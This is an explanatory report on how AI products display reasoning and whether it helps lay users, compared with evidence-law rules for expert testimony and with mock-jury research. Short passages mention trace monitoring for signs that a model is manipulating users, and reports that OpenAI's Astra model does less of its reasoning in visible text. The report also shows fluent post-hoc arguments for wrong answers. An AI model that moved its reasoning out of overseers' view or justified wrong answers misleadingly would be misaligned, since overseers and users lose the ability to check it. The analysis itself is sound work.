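# When displayed AI reasoning helps or misleads non-expert users

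## What AI systems display as reasoning, and how to tell whether it helps

Displayed reasoning is the written steps toward an answer that an AI product shows the user along with the answer. Chatbots commonly put it under a heading such as "thinking". OpenAI introduced o1, a model built around such text, in September 2024, and Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek now offer models of the same type. Depending on the product, the user may see the working itself, a shortened version written by another model, or a justification composed after the fact.

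Displayed reasoning matters most to non-expert users, who cannot reliably check an answer from their own knowledge of the subject. A mathematician can check a proof without commentary from the system that produced it, but someone asking whether two medicines interact usually cannot check the reply, and the displayed steps are part of the little they have to go on. The steps are useful if they help the person notice a wrong answer, and harmful if they only make every answer look better supported. Courts have faced a similar problem for much longer, since jurors must decide whether to believe experts in fields they do not know.

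### Trace, summary and post-hoc explanation

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers, so that later tokens can build on intermediate results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1 as a reasoning model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes the method as an extension of the older trick of adding "think step by step" to a prompt. OpenAI now tells developers to expect the working for one response to take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

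A reasoning trace is a model's working exactly as the model generated it. Researchers also call it the chain of thought, and Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, likens it to notes on a scratchpad. A reasoning summary is a shortened or rewritten version of the trace. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes once the answer exists.

One question can show all three. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, uses this sample: what is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, that is, the largest whole number that divides both? The answer is 21. A trace, invented here, might run like this:

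> 462 is 6 times 77. Does 77 go into 1071? 77 × 13 is 1001 and 77 × 14 is 1078, so it doesn't. I'll use remainders instead. 1071 minus 2 × 462 leaves 147. 462 minus 3 × 147 leaves 21. 147 is exactly 7 × 21, so the greatest common divisor is 21.

A summary, adapted from Anthropic's sample, keeps the method and loses the false start:

> The Euclidean algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves 0, so the answer is 21.

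And a post-hoc explanation, also invented, argues for the result:

> The answer is 21 because 21 divides both numbers: 1071 = 21 × 51 and 462 = 21 × 22. Since 51 and 22 have no common factor, no larger number divides both.

The last of these is arguably the best argument for 21, because anyone with a calculator can check most of it. It doesn't describe how the model reached the answer, though even a trace may not reflect what drove it. A model can also write an equally fluent argument for a wrong answer. If it had answered 7, it could have written "7 divides both numbers, since 1071 = 7 × 153 and 462 = 7 × 66." That arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out that 3 divides both 153 and 66, which makes 21 a larger common divisor. Because both equations are true, a reader needs to know the subject to notice the omission.

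Experimenters can show the three forms separately, but products often blur them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave separate groups of people a trace from DeepSeek's R1 model, a second model's summary of that trace, or a third model's post-hoc argument for R1's answer. Commercial chatbots don't label these forms for users. Someone who asks "why?" after a reply receives a post-hoc explanation, which may look much like the "thinking" text above it.

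### What the main products show

Practice has changed since 2024, and the companies have not all moved in the same direction.

OpenAI withheld raw traces when it launched o1 and still does. Developers who build on its models can request a summary. In ChatGPT, the reasoning typically sits in a drop-down panel that users can open or ignore (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026, *Explaining Too Much?*). The summaries have not always been accurate. In February 2025, when OpenAI began to show more of o3-mini's reasoning, a news report described the summaries for o1 and its successor o3-mini as "at times erroneous" (*openai now reveals more of its o3 mini models thought process*, 2025). Some summaries also contain nothing a reader could check. In OpenAI's own sample, which answers a question about the capital of France, the summary gives no grounds for the answer beyond calling Paris "a well-known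 fact". The rest is about whether to add a hint of the city's charm and the decision to keep the reply short.

Anthropic's Claude models used to return their full reasoning, but newer ones return none by default. AWS's *Extended thinking*, Amazon's guide to running Claude on its cloud service, says that at an early stage of this change, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking text, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries and customers had to contact their account team for the full text. Today, according to Anthropic, no display setting returns the raw trace, and a different model writes the summary. On newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the thinking field is empty unless the developer asks for the summary, and several of these models may refuse requests to reveal their internal reasoning in the reply.

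Google likewise returns only "thought summaries" for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 series, and only to developers who turn them on. It recommends reading the summaries when a response is unexpected, to see how the model broke down the task and reached its conclusion.

DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, by contrast, documents V4 models that return the trace itself in a field beside the answer, with thinking on by default. In one sample, a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, and the model writes in its trace that it needs to look up tomorrow's date before calling the weather tool. The models are open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek publishes their trained parameters, so anyone who runs a copy can read the whole trace without the company's permission.

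All of these guides address developers, who decide what their own users see. But developers can only show what they receive, and a firm that builds a legal or medical assistant on the standard interfaces to Claude, GPT or Gemini never receives a raw trace. Palod and colleagues observe that users of the AI companies' own products also seem to see a summary. Outsiders cannot confirm this because they have no raw trace to compare it with.

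When OpenAI first explained why it withheld reasoning traces, in a passage Willison quotes, it said it hoped one day to monitor them for signs that a model was manipulating the user. For this to work, the model "must have freedom to express its thoughts in ...", so OpenAI could not train the traces to comply with its content policies. Without that training, the traces might contain things the company did not want users to see, so it hid them. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Willison took the second to mean keeping rivals from training their models on the traces, and objected that a developer who cannot see how a model evaluated a prompt has lost something important.

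OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), written for people running the company's open-weight models, warns that raw traces can contain harmful content or reveal instructions that a developer meant to keep private. It advises against showing them to end users and recommends using a summarizer model to review the text and block harmful parts, as ChatGPT does. OpenAI's current guide also mentions safeguards against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse and that omitting them lets the answer start to appear sooner. An earlier DeepSeek guide presented distillation as a selling point, offering customers the trace so that they could "view, display, and distill it".

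The reasons for withholding traces concern safety, competition and speed, apart from a vague mention of user experience. There is little discussion of whether non-experts judge answers better with or without the traces.

AI systems may also produce less reasoning text to show in future. Safety researchers said in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* traced this to a technique that also improved the model's performance. OpenAI now recommends a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, for most reasoning work. Even a careful summary of the trace will leave out any reasoning that never takes the form of text.

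### Trust, reliance, calibration and discrimination

The usual argument for showing reasoning to users is that visible steps can help them judge whether a model is on the right or wrong track, as the 2025 news report on o3-mini said. Testing that claim requires distinguishing several things that people call "trust" in everyday speech.

Trust is what a person says or feels about a system's reliability, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is whether the person follows the system's answer. Someone can call a chatbot unreliable and still paste its reply into an email. Trust can also rise without improving performance. Fernandes and colleagues had 559 people use AI to solve logic problems of the kind used in the US law school admission test. Reasoning summaries raised trust in the system, but people who saw them scored no better than those who saw only the answers.

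Discrimination is how much more often a person accepts right answers than wrong ones. It comes closest to what a display is supposed to improve. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they, or the system, are right. Some studies measure people's confidence in the system, and others measure their confidence in themselves. The results are not interchangeable, because a person can be realistic about the system's accuracy but wrong about their own ability to judge its answers.

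| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate of right answers | right answers accepted ÷ all right answers |
| Acceptance rate of wrong answers (overreliance) | wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers |
| Discrimination | acceptance rate of right answers − acceptance rate of wrong answers |
| False trust | wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted |
| Calibration bias | mean confidence − accuracy |
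| Brier score | mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if correct and 0 if not |

The term "false trust" comes from Palod and colleagues. It counts decisions rather than feelings, so it measures reliance rather than trust. It also has a flaw, because a person who accepts only one answer, which happens to be right, has a false trust of zero despite rejecting every other right answer the system gave.

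Calibration bias also has a weakness, because it compares only average confidence with average accuracy. Suppose three people each make ten judgments and get six right. The first reports 80 percent confidence every time, so their bias is +20 percentage points, which is overconfidence. The second reports 60 percent every time and has zero bias, but nobody can use that confidence to tell which six judgments are correct. The third reports 90 percent on the six correct judgments and 15 percent on the four mistakes. This also averages 60 percent and gives zero bias, but the third person's confidence is far more useful. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects this difference. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (certain and wrong every time), and the three people score 0.28, 0.24 and 0.015.

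### Two displays that a trust survey could not tell apart

In an invented example, a system gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. People who see only the answers accept 60 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. One display of reasoning, A, raises both rates by 20 percentage points, while another, B, raises only the rate for right answers.

| | Answer only | Display A | Display B |
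|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 42 | 56 | 62 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| All answers accepted | 54 | 74 | 74 |
| Acceptance rate, right answers | 60% | 80% | 88.6% |
| Acceptance rate, wrong answers | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Discrimination (percentage points) | 20 | 20 | 48.6 |
| False trust | 22.2% | 24.3% | 16.2% |
| Correct judgments (of 100) | 60 | 68 | 80 |

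The company then asks its users, who don't know which answers were right, to rate how reliable the system seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. Both groups found 74 answers in 100 convincing, so both might well give the same average rating, say 5.5, up from 4.5 without a display. The company could truthfully report that either display "increases user trust". Usage records would not reveal a difference either, because both groups followed the same number of answers. Finding out that only Display B helps users tell right answers from wrong ones requires an answer key and separate counts of how often users accepted each kind.

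Counting accepted right and wrong answers separately can change how an experiment is interpreted. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces lead people to accept answers regardless of correctness. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4 percent of right answers and 54.2 percent of wrong ones, while people who also saw the trace accepted 75.0 and 54.0 percent. The gap between the two rates therefore grew from about 6 points to 21, which looks more like Display B than Display A. Each group had only 25 people, and each rate is based on roughly 100 judgments, so the gain could be partly luck. Still, these results do not show the indiscriminate persuasion that the paper describes, at least not for traces.

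### Why the share of wrong answers matters

One row favors Display A. Correct judgments rose from 60 to 68, even though discrimination did not improve. The display made users more likely to accept any answer, and because most answers were right, they accepted 14 more right ones and only 6 more wrong ones.

The effect grows with the system's accuracy. Suppose the system is right 98 times in 100. A person who accepts every answer without reading it makes 98 correct judgments, with a false trust of 2 percent and a discrimination of zero. A person with the acceptance rates of Display B makes only about 88 correct judgments, because they reject about 11 right answers while catching one wrong one. In this example, accepting everything produces more correct judgments than Display B's acceptance rates whenever the system is right more than 84 percent of the time. If a study used such a system and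 reported only how often people judged correctly, any persuasive display would look like a success.

For this reason, experimenters often include far more errors than a good product would make. Palod and colleagues, who note that every kind of explanation appears to perform well with a near-perfect system, showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues chose ten problems, five of which the models got right. The proportion of right answers affects false trust arithmetically, but not the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers or the difference between them. At Palod and colleagues' even split, false trust with the trace was 41.9 percent. Had the system been right 95 percent of the time, the same two acceptance rates would have produced false trust of less than 4 percent.

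People's acceptance rates might change with the error rate, though. Someone who gets an error in every second answer may grow wary, while someone whose assistant has been right for weeks may stop reading the reasoning. An experiment with many errors can measure whether a display helps attentive people find them, but it is a weaker guide to what happens when errors are rare. The acceptance rate of wrong answers is then the most important figure and the hardest to estimate, because a thousand answers at 98 percent accuracy contain only about twenty mistakes.

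## How evidence law makes experts explain themselves to lay people

A juror deciding whether a drug caused a birth defect is in much the same position as a chatbot user asking whether two medicines interact. Lawyers call the juror a lay factfinder, meaning someone who must decide the facts of a case without expertise in the subject. Lay factfinders are usually jurors, but a judge sitting alone may know no more chemistry than a juror. Courts in Britain and the United States have developed detailed rules about experts' duties to lay factfinders.

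### Deference or education

Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller, in *The Common Law Theory of Experts* (1993), asked whether courts want jurors to defer to experts or to learn from them. Suppose a radiologist testifies that a broken wrist is older than the car crash that supposedly caused it. A juror who defers accepts this because a radiologist said it, while one who has learned from the testimony knows that new bone shows up on an X-ray only some weeks after a break, and sees new bone in the image taken on the day of the crash. Only the second juror would have noticed if the radiologist had been wrong.

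Allen and Miller favored educating jurors. They argued that trials should be decided by people who have understood the evidence and deliberated about it, and that jurors who simply adopt an expert's conclusion leave the decision to the expert.

The doubts about education are much older. Learned Hand, later an influential American judge, argued in 1901 that jurors cannot judge between two experts whose experience is foreign to them, since nobody would need to call the experts if they could. Hand wanted a neutral panel of specialists to advise the jury on the general scientific truths in a case. Scott Brewer's *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) added that deference doesn't solve the problem when experts disagree, because the lay person still has to choose between them. A lay person who doesn't understand the science tends to choose based on the experts' credentials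 and manner.

An expert's explanation is the most valuable part of the testimony if jurors can learn enough in the time available to test the conclusion. Otherwise, it may only make the expert sound knowledgeable, and the court would do better to ask how often experts using the same method have been right. Displayed AI reasoning raises the same question of whether lay people can test what they are told, since a user can either check the reasoning or take it as a sign that the system is competent.

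### The means of testing a conclusion

The best-known British statement of this principle comes from a Scottish case, *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh* (1953). A householder sued the city over damage that he blamed on blasting for a sewer, and the city's lawyers argued that the court had to accept their explosives expert's conclusions. Lord Cooper, Scotland's senior judge, rejected this. He held that experts must give the judge or jury the "necessary scientific criteria for testing the accuracy of their conclusions", so that the judge or jury can apply those criteria to the facts and form an independent view. He said the parties had asked for a court's decision, not an "oracular pronouncement by an expert".

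Giving a judge the means to test a conclusion is a higher standard than giving reasons. "The blast was too weak to crack a wall" is a reason. The means of testing it would include how strong a vibration cracks walls of that kind, how vibration fades with distance, and the measurements for this blast and this house. With these, a judge can work out whether the conclusion follows and see which figure the other side should challenge.

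The UK Supreme Court relied on *Davie* in *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016). Tracey Kennedy, a home carer, had slipped on an icy path in Glasgow while visiting a client. A health and safety consultant testified for her that employers could buy anti-slip attachments for shoes. Scotland's appeal court held that much of the consultant's evidence was inadmissible, but the Supreme Court disagreed and ruled for Kennedy. It said courts should consider whether the evidence will help, whether the witness has the necessary knowledge and experience, whether the witness is impartial, and whether the evidence rests on a reliable body of knowledge. Lord Cooper had said that an expert's mere assertion of a conclusion normally carries little weight. The justices thought this was too mild and called such evidence worthless.

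However, only part of the *Kennedy* test concerns the explanation. A witness could give a clear explanation and still fail for being partial or because their field is unsound.

### What a US judge checks first

American federal courts put more of the burden on the judge, who decides under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 whether the jury will hear the expert. The Supreme Court gave the rule much of its present meaning in three cases in the 1990s.

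In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of published data. The Court held that a trial judge must make sure that scientific testimony is both relevant and reliable. It suggested questions about the theory or technique rather than about how clear or convincing the expert sounds: whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique gives wrong results, whether any standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

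*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned the step from an expert's data to the expert's conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed his exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. His experts cited studies in which infant mice developed tumors after researchers injected them with massive doses. But Joiner was an adult with far lower exposure, and the mice had a different kind of tumor. The Court held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert", meaning only by the expert's word. A judge may find "simply too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

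The experts in *Joiner* gave their reasons and cited real studies, which someone unfamiliar with toxicology could easily have read as support. The weakness was in the inference from the studies to the conclusion. Displayed AI reasoning can go wrong in the same way, and fluent steps can keep a reader from noticing.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to check that testimony is reliable from scientists to all experts, including those who rely on practical experience. After a minivan's tire blew out and a passenger died, an analyst inspected the tire by sight and touch. The analyst ruled out misuse because of small differences in wear, and so blamed a defect. But the analyst could not say with any certainty whether the tire had traveled less than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000, a question that nothing in the analyst's own account would have prompted. The Court thought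 a judge could reasonably doubt that a method too imprecise to estimate mileage was precise enough to rule out misuse.

An amendment in 2000 wrote the main lessons of these cases into Rule 702, and another in December 2023 tightened it. The party offering the expert must now show the judge that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the factfinder
- the testimony rests on enough facts or data
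- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Judges were already supposed to apply the more-likely-than-not standard. But many courts had left the requirements for the jury to weigh, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. In its note to the 2023 amendment, the committee reasoned that jurors may lack the knowledge to tell whether a method is reliable, or whether an expert's conclusion goes further than the method can support. The committee was therefore unwilling to rely on the expert's explanation alone for either question.

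### The written report

Long before a civil trial, the opposing side receives the expert's reasoning in writing. Civil Rule 26(a)(2)(B) requires a report from any expert whom a party has hired to testify. The expert must sign it, and it must contain six things:

1. Every opinion the expert will give, with "the basis and reasons for them".
2. The facts or data the expert considered. This is broader than what the expert relied on, so it includes material that pointed the other way.
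3. Any exhibits the expert will use to summarize or support the opinions.
4. The expert's qualifications, including everything they have published in the past ten years. An opponent can search this for statements that contradict the new opinion.
5. Every other case in which the expert has testified in the past four years, at trial or in a pretrial interview under oath. The list may show that an expert always appears for the same side.
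6. What the expert is being paid for the work and the testimony.

If a party leaves something out without good reason, the judge can exclude it from the trial. The Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026) has recommended amendments to Rule 26, but none can take effect before December 2027.

Only the first three items concern the reasoning. The others help an opponent judge the expert, even if the opponent can't follow the science. The jury may never see the report, because judges often exclude it as hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it says is true. The report's main reader is the opposing lawyer, who looks for mistakes, usually with another expert's help.

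### Three rules that limit disclosure

More explanation is not always better under these rules. Three of them deliberately hold something back.

Evidence Rule 705 lets experts state an opinion, and their reasons for it, without first testifying to the underlying facts or data. Previously, a lawyer often had to recite all the assumed facts in one long hypothetical question and then ask what the expert concluded from them. Critics complained that these questions were slow and let the lawyer make a speech in the middle of the evidence. Under Rule 705, the cross-examiner is responsible for bringing out the underlying facts. The drafters recognized that this is fair only if the cross-examiner knows those facts beforehand, and one purpose of the expert's written report is to provide them.

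Evidence Rule 703 lets experts base opinions on material that the jury could not normally hear, if experts in their field reasonably rely on it. A doctor, for example, may base a diagnosis on a report from a nurse or relative that would be inadmissible hearsay. But the party that called the doctor may reveal the report to jurors only if its value in helping them evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. The rule sets this limit because jurors may take the report as proof of what it describes, when they should use it only to understand how the doctor reasoned.

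In criminal cases, the Constitution also limits expert testimony. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that a forensic expert could not present an absent analyst's findings as the basis for an opinion if those findings were testimonial, which broadly means that the analyst made them for use in a prosecution. The defendant had no chance to question the analyst. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such findings without revealing them. Furman reports that the evidence committee shelved any change to Rule 703 in May 2026.

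Since December 2010, Civil Rule 26(b)(4) has protected drafts of expert reports and most communications between experts and the lawyers who hired them. Before then, many courts let opponents demand all of it. The committee that drafted the change said that costs had risen and that lawyers had become guarded with their own witnesses. Some lawyers hired two sets of experts, one to consult frankly and the other to testify. Experts also avoided leaving anything for an opponent to find, for example by not taking notes or writing drafts. The old rule was meant to reveal how an opinion had developed, but it discouraged people from recording that.

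Keeping drafts from opponents can hide a lawyer's influence on an opinion that the expert presents as independent. The committee partly addressed this problem by letting opponents find out what the lawyer paid the expert, which facts the lawyer supplied that the expert considered, and which of the lawyer's assumptions the expert relied on. Opponents can also ask the expert about other methods or analyses, whether or not the expert tried them.

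OpenAI made a related argument for hiding its models' raw reasoning traces, saying that training the traces to suit readers would make them less useful for monitoring. Both arguments assume that working notes change when they are written for an audience. But the court rule can safely protect drafts because the expert's finished report must be complete and signed, and an opponent can question the expert about it. Chatbot users who see only a summary have no such check, since asking the chatbot about it only produces another post-hoc explanation.

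### What surrounds an explanation in court

By the time jurors hear an expert's explanation, the judge has screened the method, and the opposing lawyer has read the report and usually questioned the expert under oath. The other side may also have hired its own expert. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court said that the proper means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence are "vigorous cross-examination," contrary evidence, and careful instructions to the jury.

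A lay reader could check the arithmetic in the argument that 7 is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, find it correct, and still be misled, because a common factor of 3 is missing. In court, the other side's mathematician would notice the missing factor and the lawyer would ask about it, so the jurors would not have to think of the question themselves.

| Safeguard | Juror in a US civil trial | Chatbot user |
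|---|---|---|
| Screening | A judge has found the method probably reliable for this case | The company tests the model before release, but no independent person screens the answer |
| Reasons and data | The expert testifies, after giving the other side a full report | A trace, a summary or nothing, depending on the product |
| Questioning | An opposing lawyer questions the expert under oath | The user can ask follow-up questions |
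| Second expert | Often, if the other side can afford one | Only if the user looks for one |
| Past record | The other side has lists of publications and testimony | Published test scores, rarely for the user's kind of question |
| Pay and interests | The other side knows the fee and can raise it | A general idea of how the company makes money |
| Warning | The judge tells jurors that they may reject the opinion | Often a standing notice that the system can make mistakes |

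Chatbot users have some of these protections in a weaker form. They can ask "are you sure?" or put the same question to a rival product. But the users who most need a good cross-examination are the least able to conduct one. And unlike an opposing party's expert, a second chatbot has no client with a reason to look for the first one's mistake, and it may make the same one.

In other ways the user is freer than the juror. Judges forbid jurors to do their own research, while a user can look up the two medicines or call a pharmacist. Many jurors also can't question the expert. Furman recounts that the evidence committee drafted safeguards for judges who let jurors question witnesses, but some members of its parent committee feared that a rule would encourage the practice. The draft went into a handbook for trial judges instead.

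Trials can use these safeguards because they concern a few disputed questions with a lot at stake, and even then many parties can't pay for an expert. No one could hold a hearing over every chatbot reply. How well the safeguards work on jurors is a separate question that jury researchers have studied. Courts trust lay people with expert reasoning on the assumption that others have tested it first, but a chatbot's displayed reasoning usually reaches the user without such testing.

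### Proposed Rule 707

American rulemakers have had to consider what should happen when a machine supplies an opinion without an expert. Rule 702 requires an expert witness who relies on an AI system to justify doing so, but the rule covers only witnesses. Furman gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

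The evidence committee responded by proposing Rule 707. The version published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if that rule would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The law firm Proskauer cites the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor had missed something. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

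After public comment, the committee prepared a longer draft, which it discussed in May 2026. Furman's report sets out its five parts:

- **Requirements.** The party offering the AI output must establish that it will help the factfinder, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case.
- **Proof.** This "ordinarily requires" an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances the judge may accept other proof of reliability.
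- **Notice.** The other side must receive reasonable notice, so that it has a fair opportunity to respond.
- **Judicial notice.** The rule does not cover facts that a court can accept without proof. The committee's reporter gave distances on Google Maps as an example.
- **Definition.** Artificial intelligence means a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set.

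The part on proof is less strict than two alternatives the committee considered. One would always have required an expert to establish reliability before the judge. The other would also have required an expert at trial, whom the opposing lawyer could question. Under the version members preferred, a judge could hear from an expert beforehand and the jury could then receive the output with no expert present. The draft note acknowledges the concern that lawyers cannot cross-examine a machine. It suggests that judges consider warning jurors that AI output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

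When nobody can explain how a system works, the same note advises judges to find, in most cases, that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this if an expert describes how developers trained the system and shows, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. The note also tells judges to ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. Good enough evidence of reliability can therefore replace an explanation. The draft does not mention reasoning that a model writes about its own answer. A party might offer such reasoning as information about how the process works, but would still have to prove that the process is reliable.

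The committee received 59 written public comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Supporters pointed to a gap that parties could already exploit. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the committee in May that defenders were seeing such evidence in their cases. Owens distinguished two uses of Cellebrite, a tool for examining phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but using an AI tool to infer from those contents who is connected to whom is an analyst's work. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, warned that a judge could currently admit such an inference through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

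The Justice Department opposed any Rule 707, arguing that the problem had yet to appear in court and that judges could handle it with their existing powers. Testimony in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) also said that parties were unlikely to offer AI output without an expert. The two sides disagree partly about facts, but they also have different roles. Prosecutors would often have to satisfy the new rule, while public defenders represent the people prosecutors use such evidence against.

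Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Proskauer reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, worried about the rule's effect on routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Some commenters worried that the cost of technical experts would favor richer parties. More fundamentally, *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), from the legal advocacy group Washington Legal Foundation, argued that the published text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Several commenters feared that it would let parties present AI opinions without an expert. The revised draft partly addresses this objection by normally requiring an expert, but it doesn't guarantee that the jury will hear from one.

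In *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, Bellin looks for an answer in the rule against hearsay. Furman's committee thought that rule probably would not apply, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

No version of Rule 707 is in force. On May 7, 2026, the evidence committee decided that the revised draft would need a second round of public comment, but chose to consult technical experts and practicing lawyers first. The only evidence rule that the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure sent forward for approval in September concerned the use of past convictions against witnesses. The evidence committee met again in Boston on October 15. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a panel there on deepfakes, which a separate draft rule covers, but mentions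 no decision on Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

When the committee held back the proposal in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. If a revived proposal is published in the summer of 2027, it would probably take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

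## Jury research on how lay people weigh expert explanations

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court assumed that cross-examination, opposing evidence and a judge's instructions would protect jurors from weak science. Psychologists have been testing that assumption ever since, mostly with mock jurors, who read or watch an invented trial and then say how they would decide it. Researchers give each group a different version of the same trial. If the versions differ only in whether an expert explains the method, any gap in the verdicts too large for chance comes from the explanation.

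### Credentials and difficult testimony

Scott Brewer argued that lay people who can't follow the science tend to choose between experts by their credentials. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel had already tested this idea in *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996). They paid 54 people around Princeton, New Jersey, to watch an hour-long video of a trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, the chemicals at issue in *Joiner*. The company admitted the exposure, so the only question was whether PCBs had caused the cancer. Each side called one expert.

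The researchers made four versions of the worker's expert. He had either prestigious degrees, 45 published articles and a job editing a journal, or degrees from obscure colleges and far fewer publications. He also spoke either plainly or technically. In the plain version, he said that PCBs gave laboratory animals liver disease, while in the technical version he listed "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions conveyed the same information.

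| Worker's expert | Found for the worker | Average estimate that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, impressive credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, impressive credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Stronger credentials made the expert more persuasive only when he used jargon that was hard to understand. When the testimony was in plain language, the expert with weaker credentials was somewhat more persuasive, though that difference could be due to chance. The expert with stronger credentials also persuaded more people with jargon than with plain language.

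However, the groups were tiny: the 91 percent is about 11 people out of 12, and the 64 percent below it is about 10 out of 16. Cooper and colleagues reported a probability of 0.001 that chance alone would produce such a gap. The same statistical test on those counts gives about 0.18, which is weak evidence. The estimates in the last column show a clearer difference, but they come from the same few people.

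On a true-or-false quiz about the trial, people averaged 7.3 out of 10, and their scores did not differ between versions. Those who heard the technical testimony could repeat what the expert had said, but they still seem to have relied on his credentials to decide whether to believe it. Testimony that people can remember does not by itself meet Lord Cooper's standard in *Davie*, that experts should supply the means of testing their conclusions.

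### Becoming more skeptical versus becoming better at spotting errors

Everyone in the Princeton experiment heard the same science, so the experiment couldn't show whether jurors can tell sound research from unsound. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Margaret Bull Kovera, a psychologist who has spent much of her career on this question, reviews the results of experiments that vary the research itself.

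In one series of experiments, an expert in a sexual harassment case described a study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behavior toward women at work. Some participants read about a sound study. Others read about a study that had no control group, had a second difference between the groups that could explain the result, or was run by researchers whose expectations could have influenced its subjects. Mock jurors in several studies failed to recognize these flaws.

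Judges and lawyers did little better. Judges' decisions about whether to admit the harassment expert did not depend on the quality of the study. Ninety-five percent of the lawyers said they would ask the judge to exclude the expert, but they said so whether the study was good or bad, and they rarely planned to ask about the actual flaws.

Hearing from an opposing expert does not necessarily help jurors judge the quality of research. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025), a review of the field, describes a 2008 experiment in which Lora Levett and Kovera gave community members a case summary with expert testimony for the defense, based on either good or poor research. Some participants also read testimony from an expert for the other side. Those participants were more skeptical of the defense expert, even when the defense expert's research was good. Participants noticed some difference in quality,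 but the opposing expert did not make them more sensitive to it. Kovera's explanation is that jurors took the disagreement as a sign that scientists in the field had not accepted the research, and then doubted both experts.

This is a poor substitute for spotting errors, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose jurors who hear no opposing expert believe 70 percent of sound testimony and 60 percent of flawed testimony.

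| | Believe sound testimony | Believe flawed testimony | Discrimination (percentage points) | Correct judgments if 80 of 100 experts are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 70% | 60% | 10 | 64 |
| Jurors become more skeptical | 50% | 40% | 10 | 52 |
| Jurors become better at spotting flaws | 70% | 30% | 40 | 70 |
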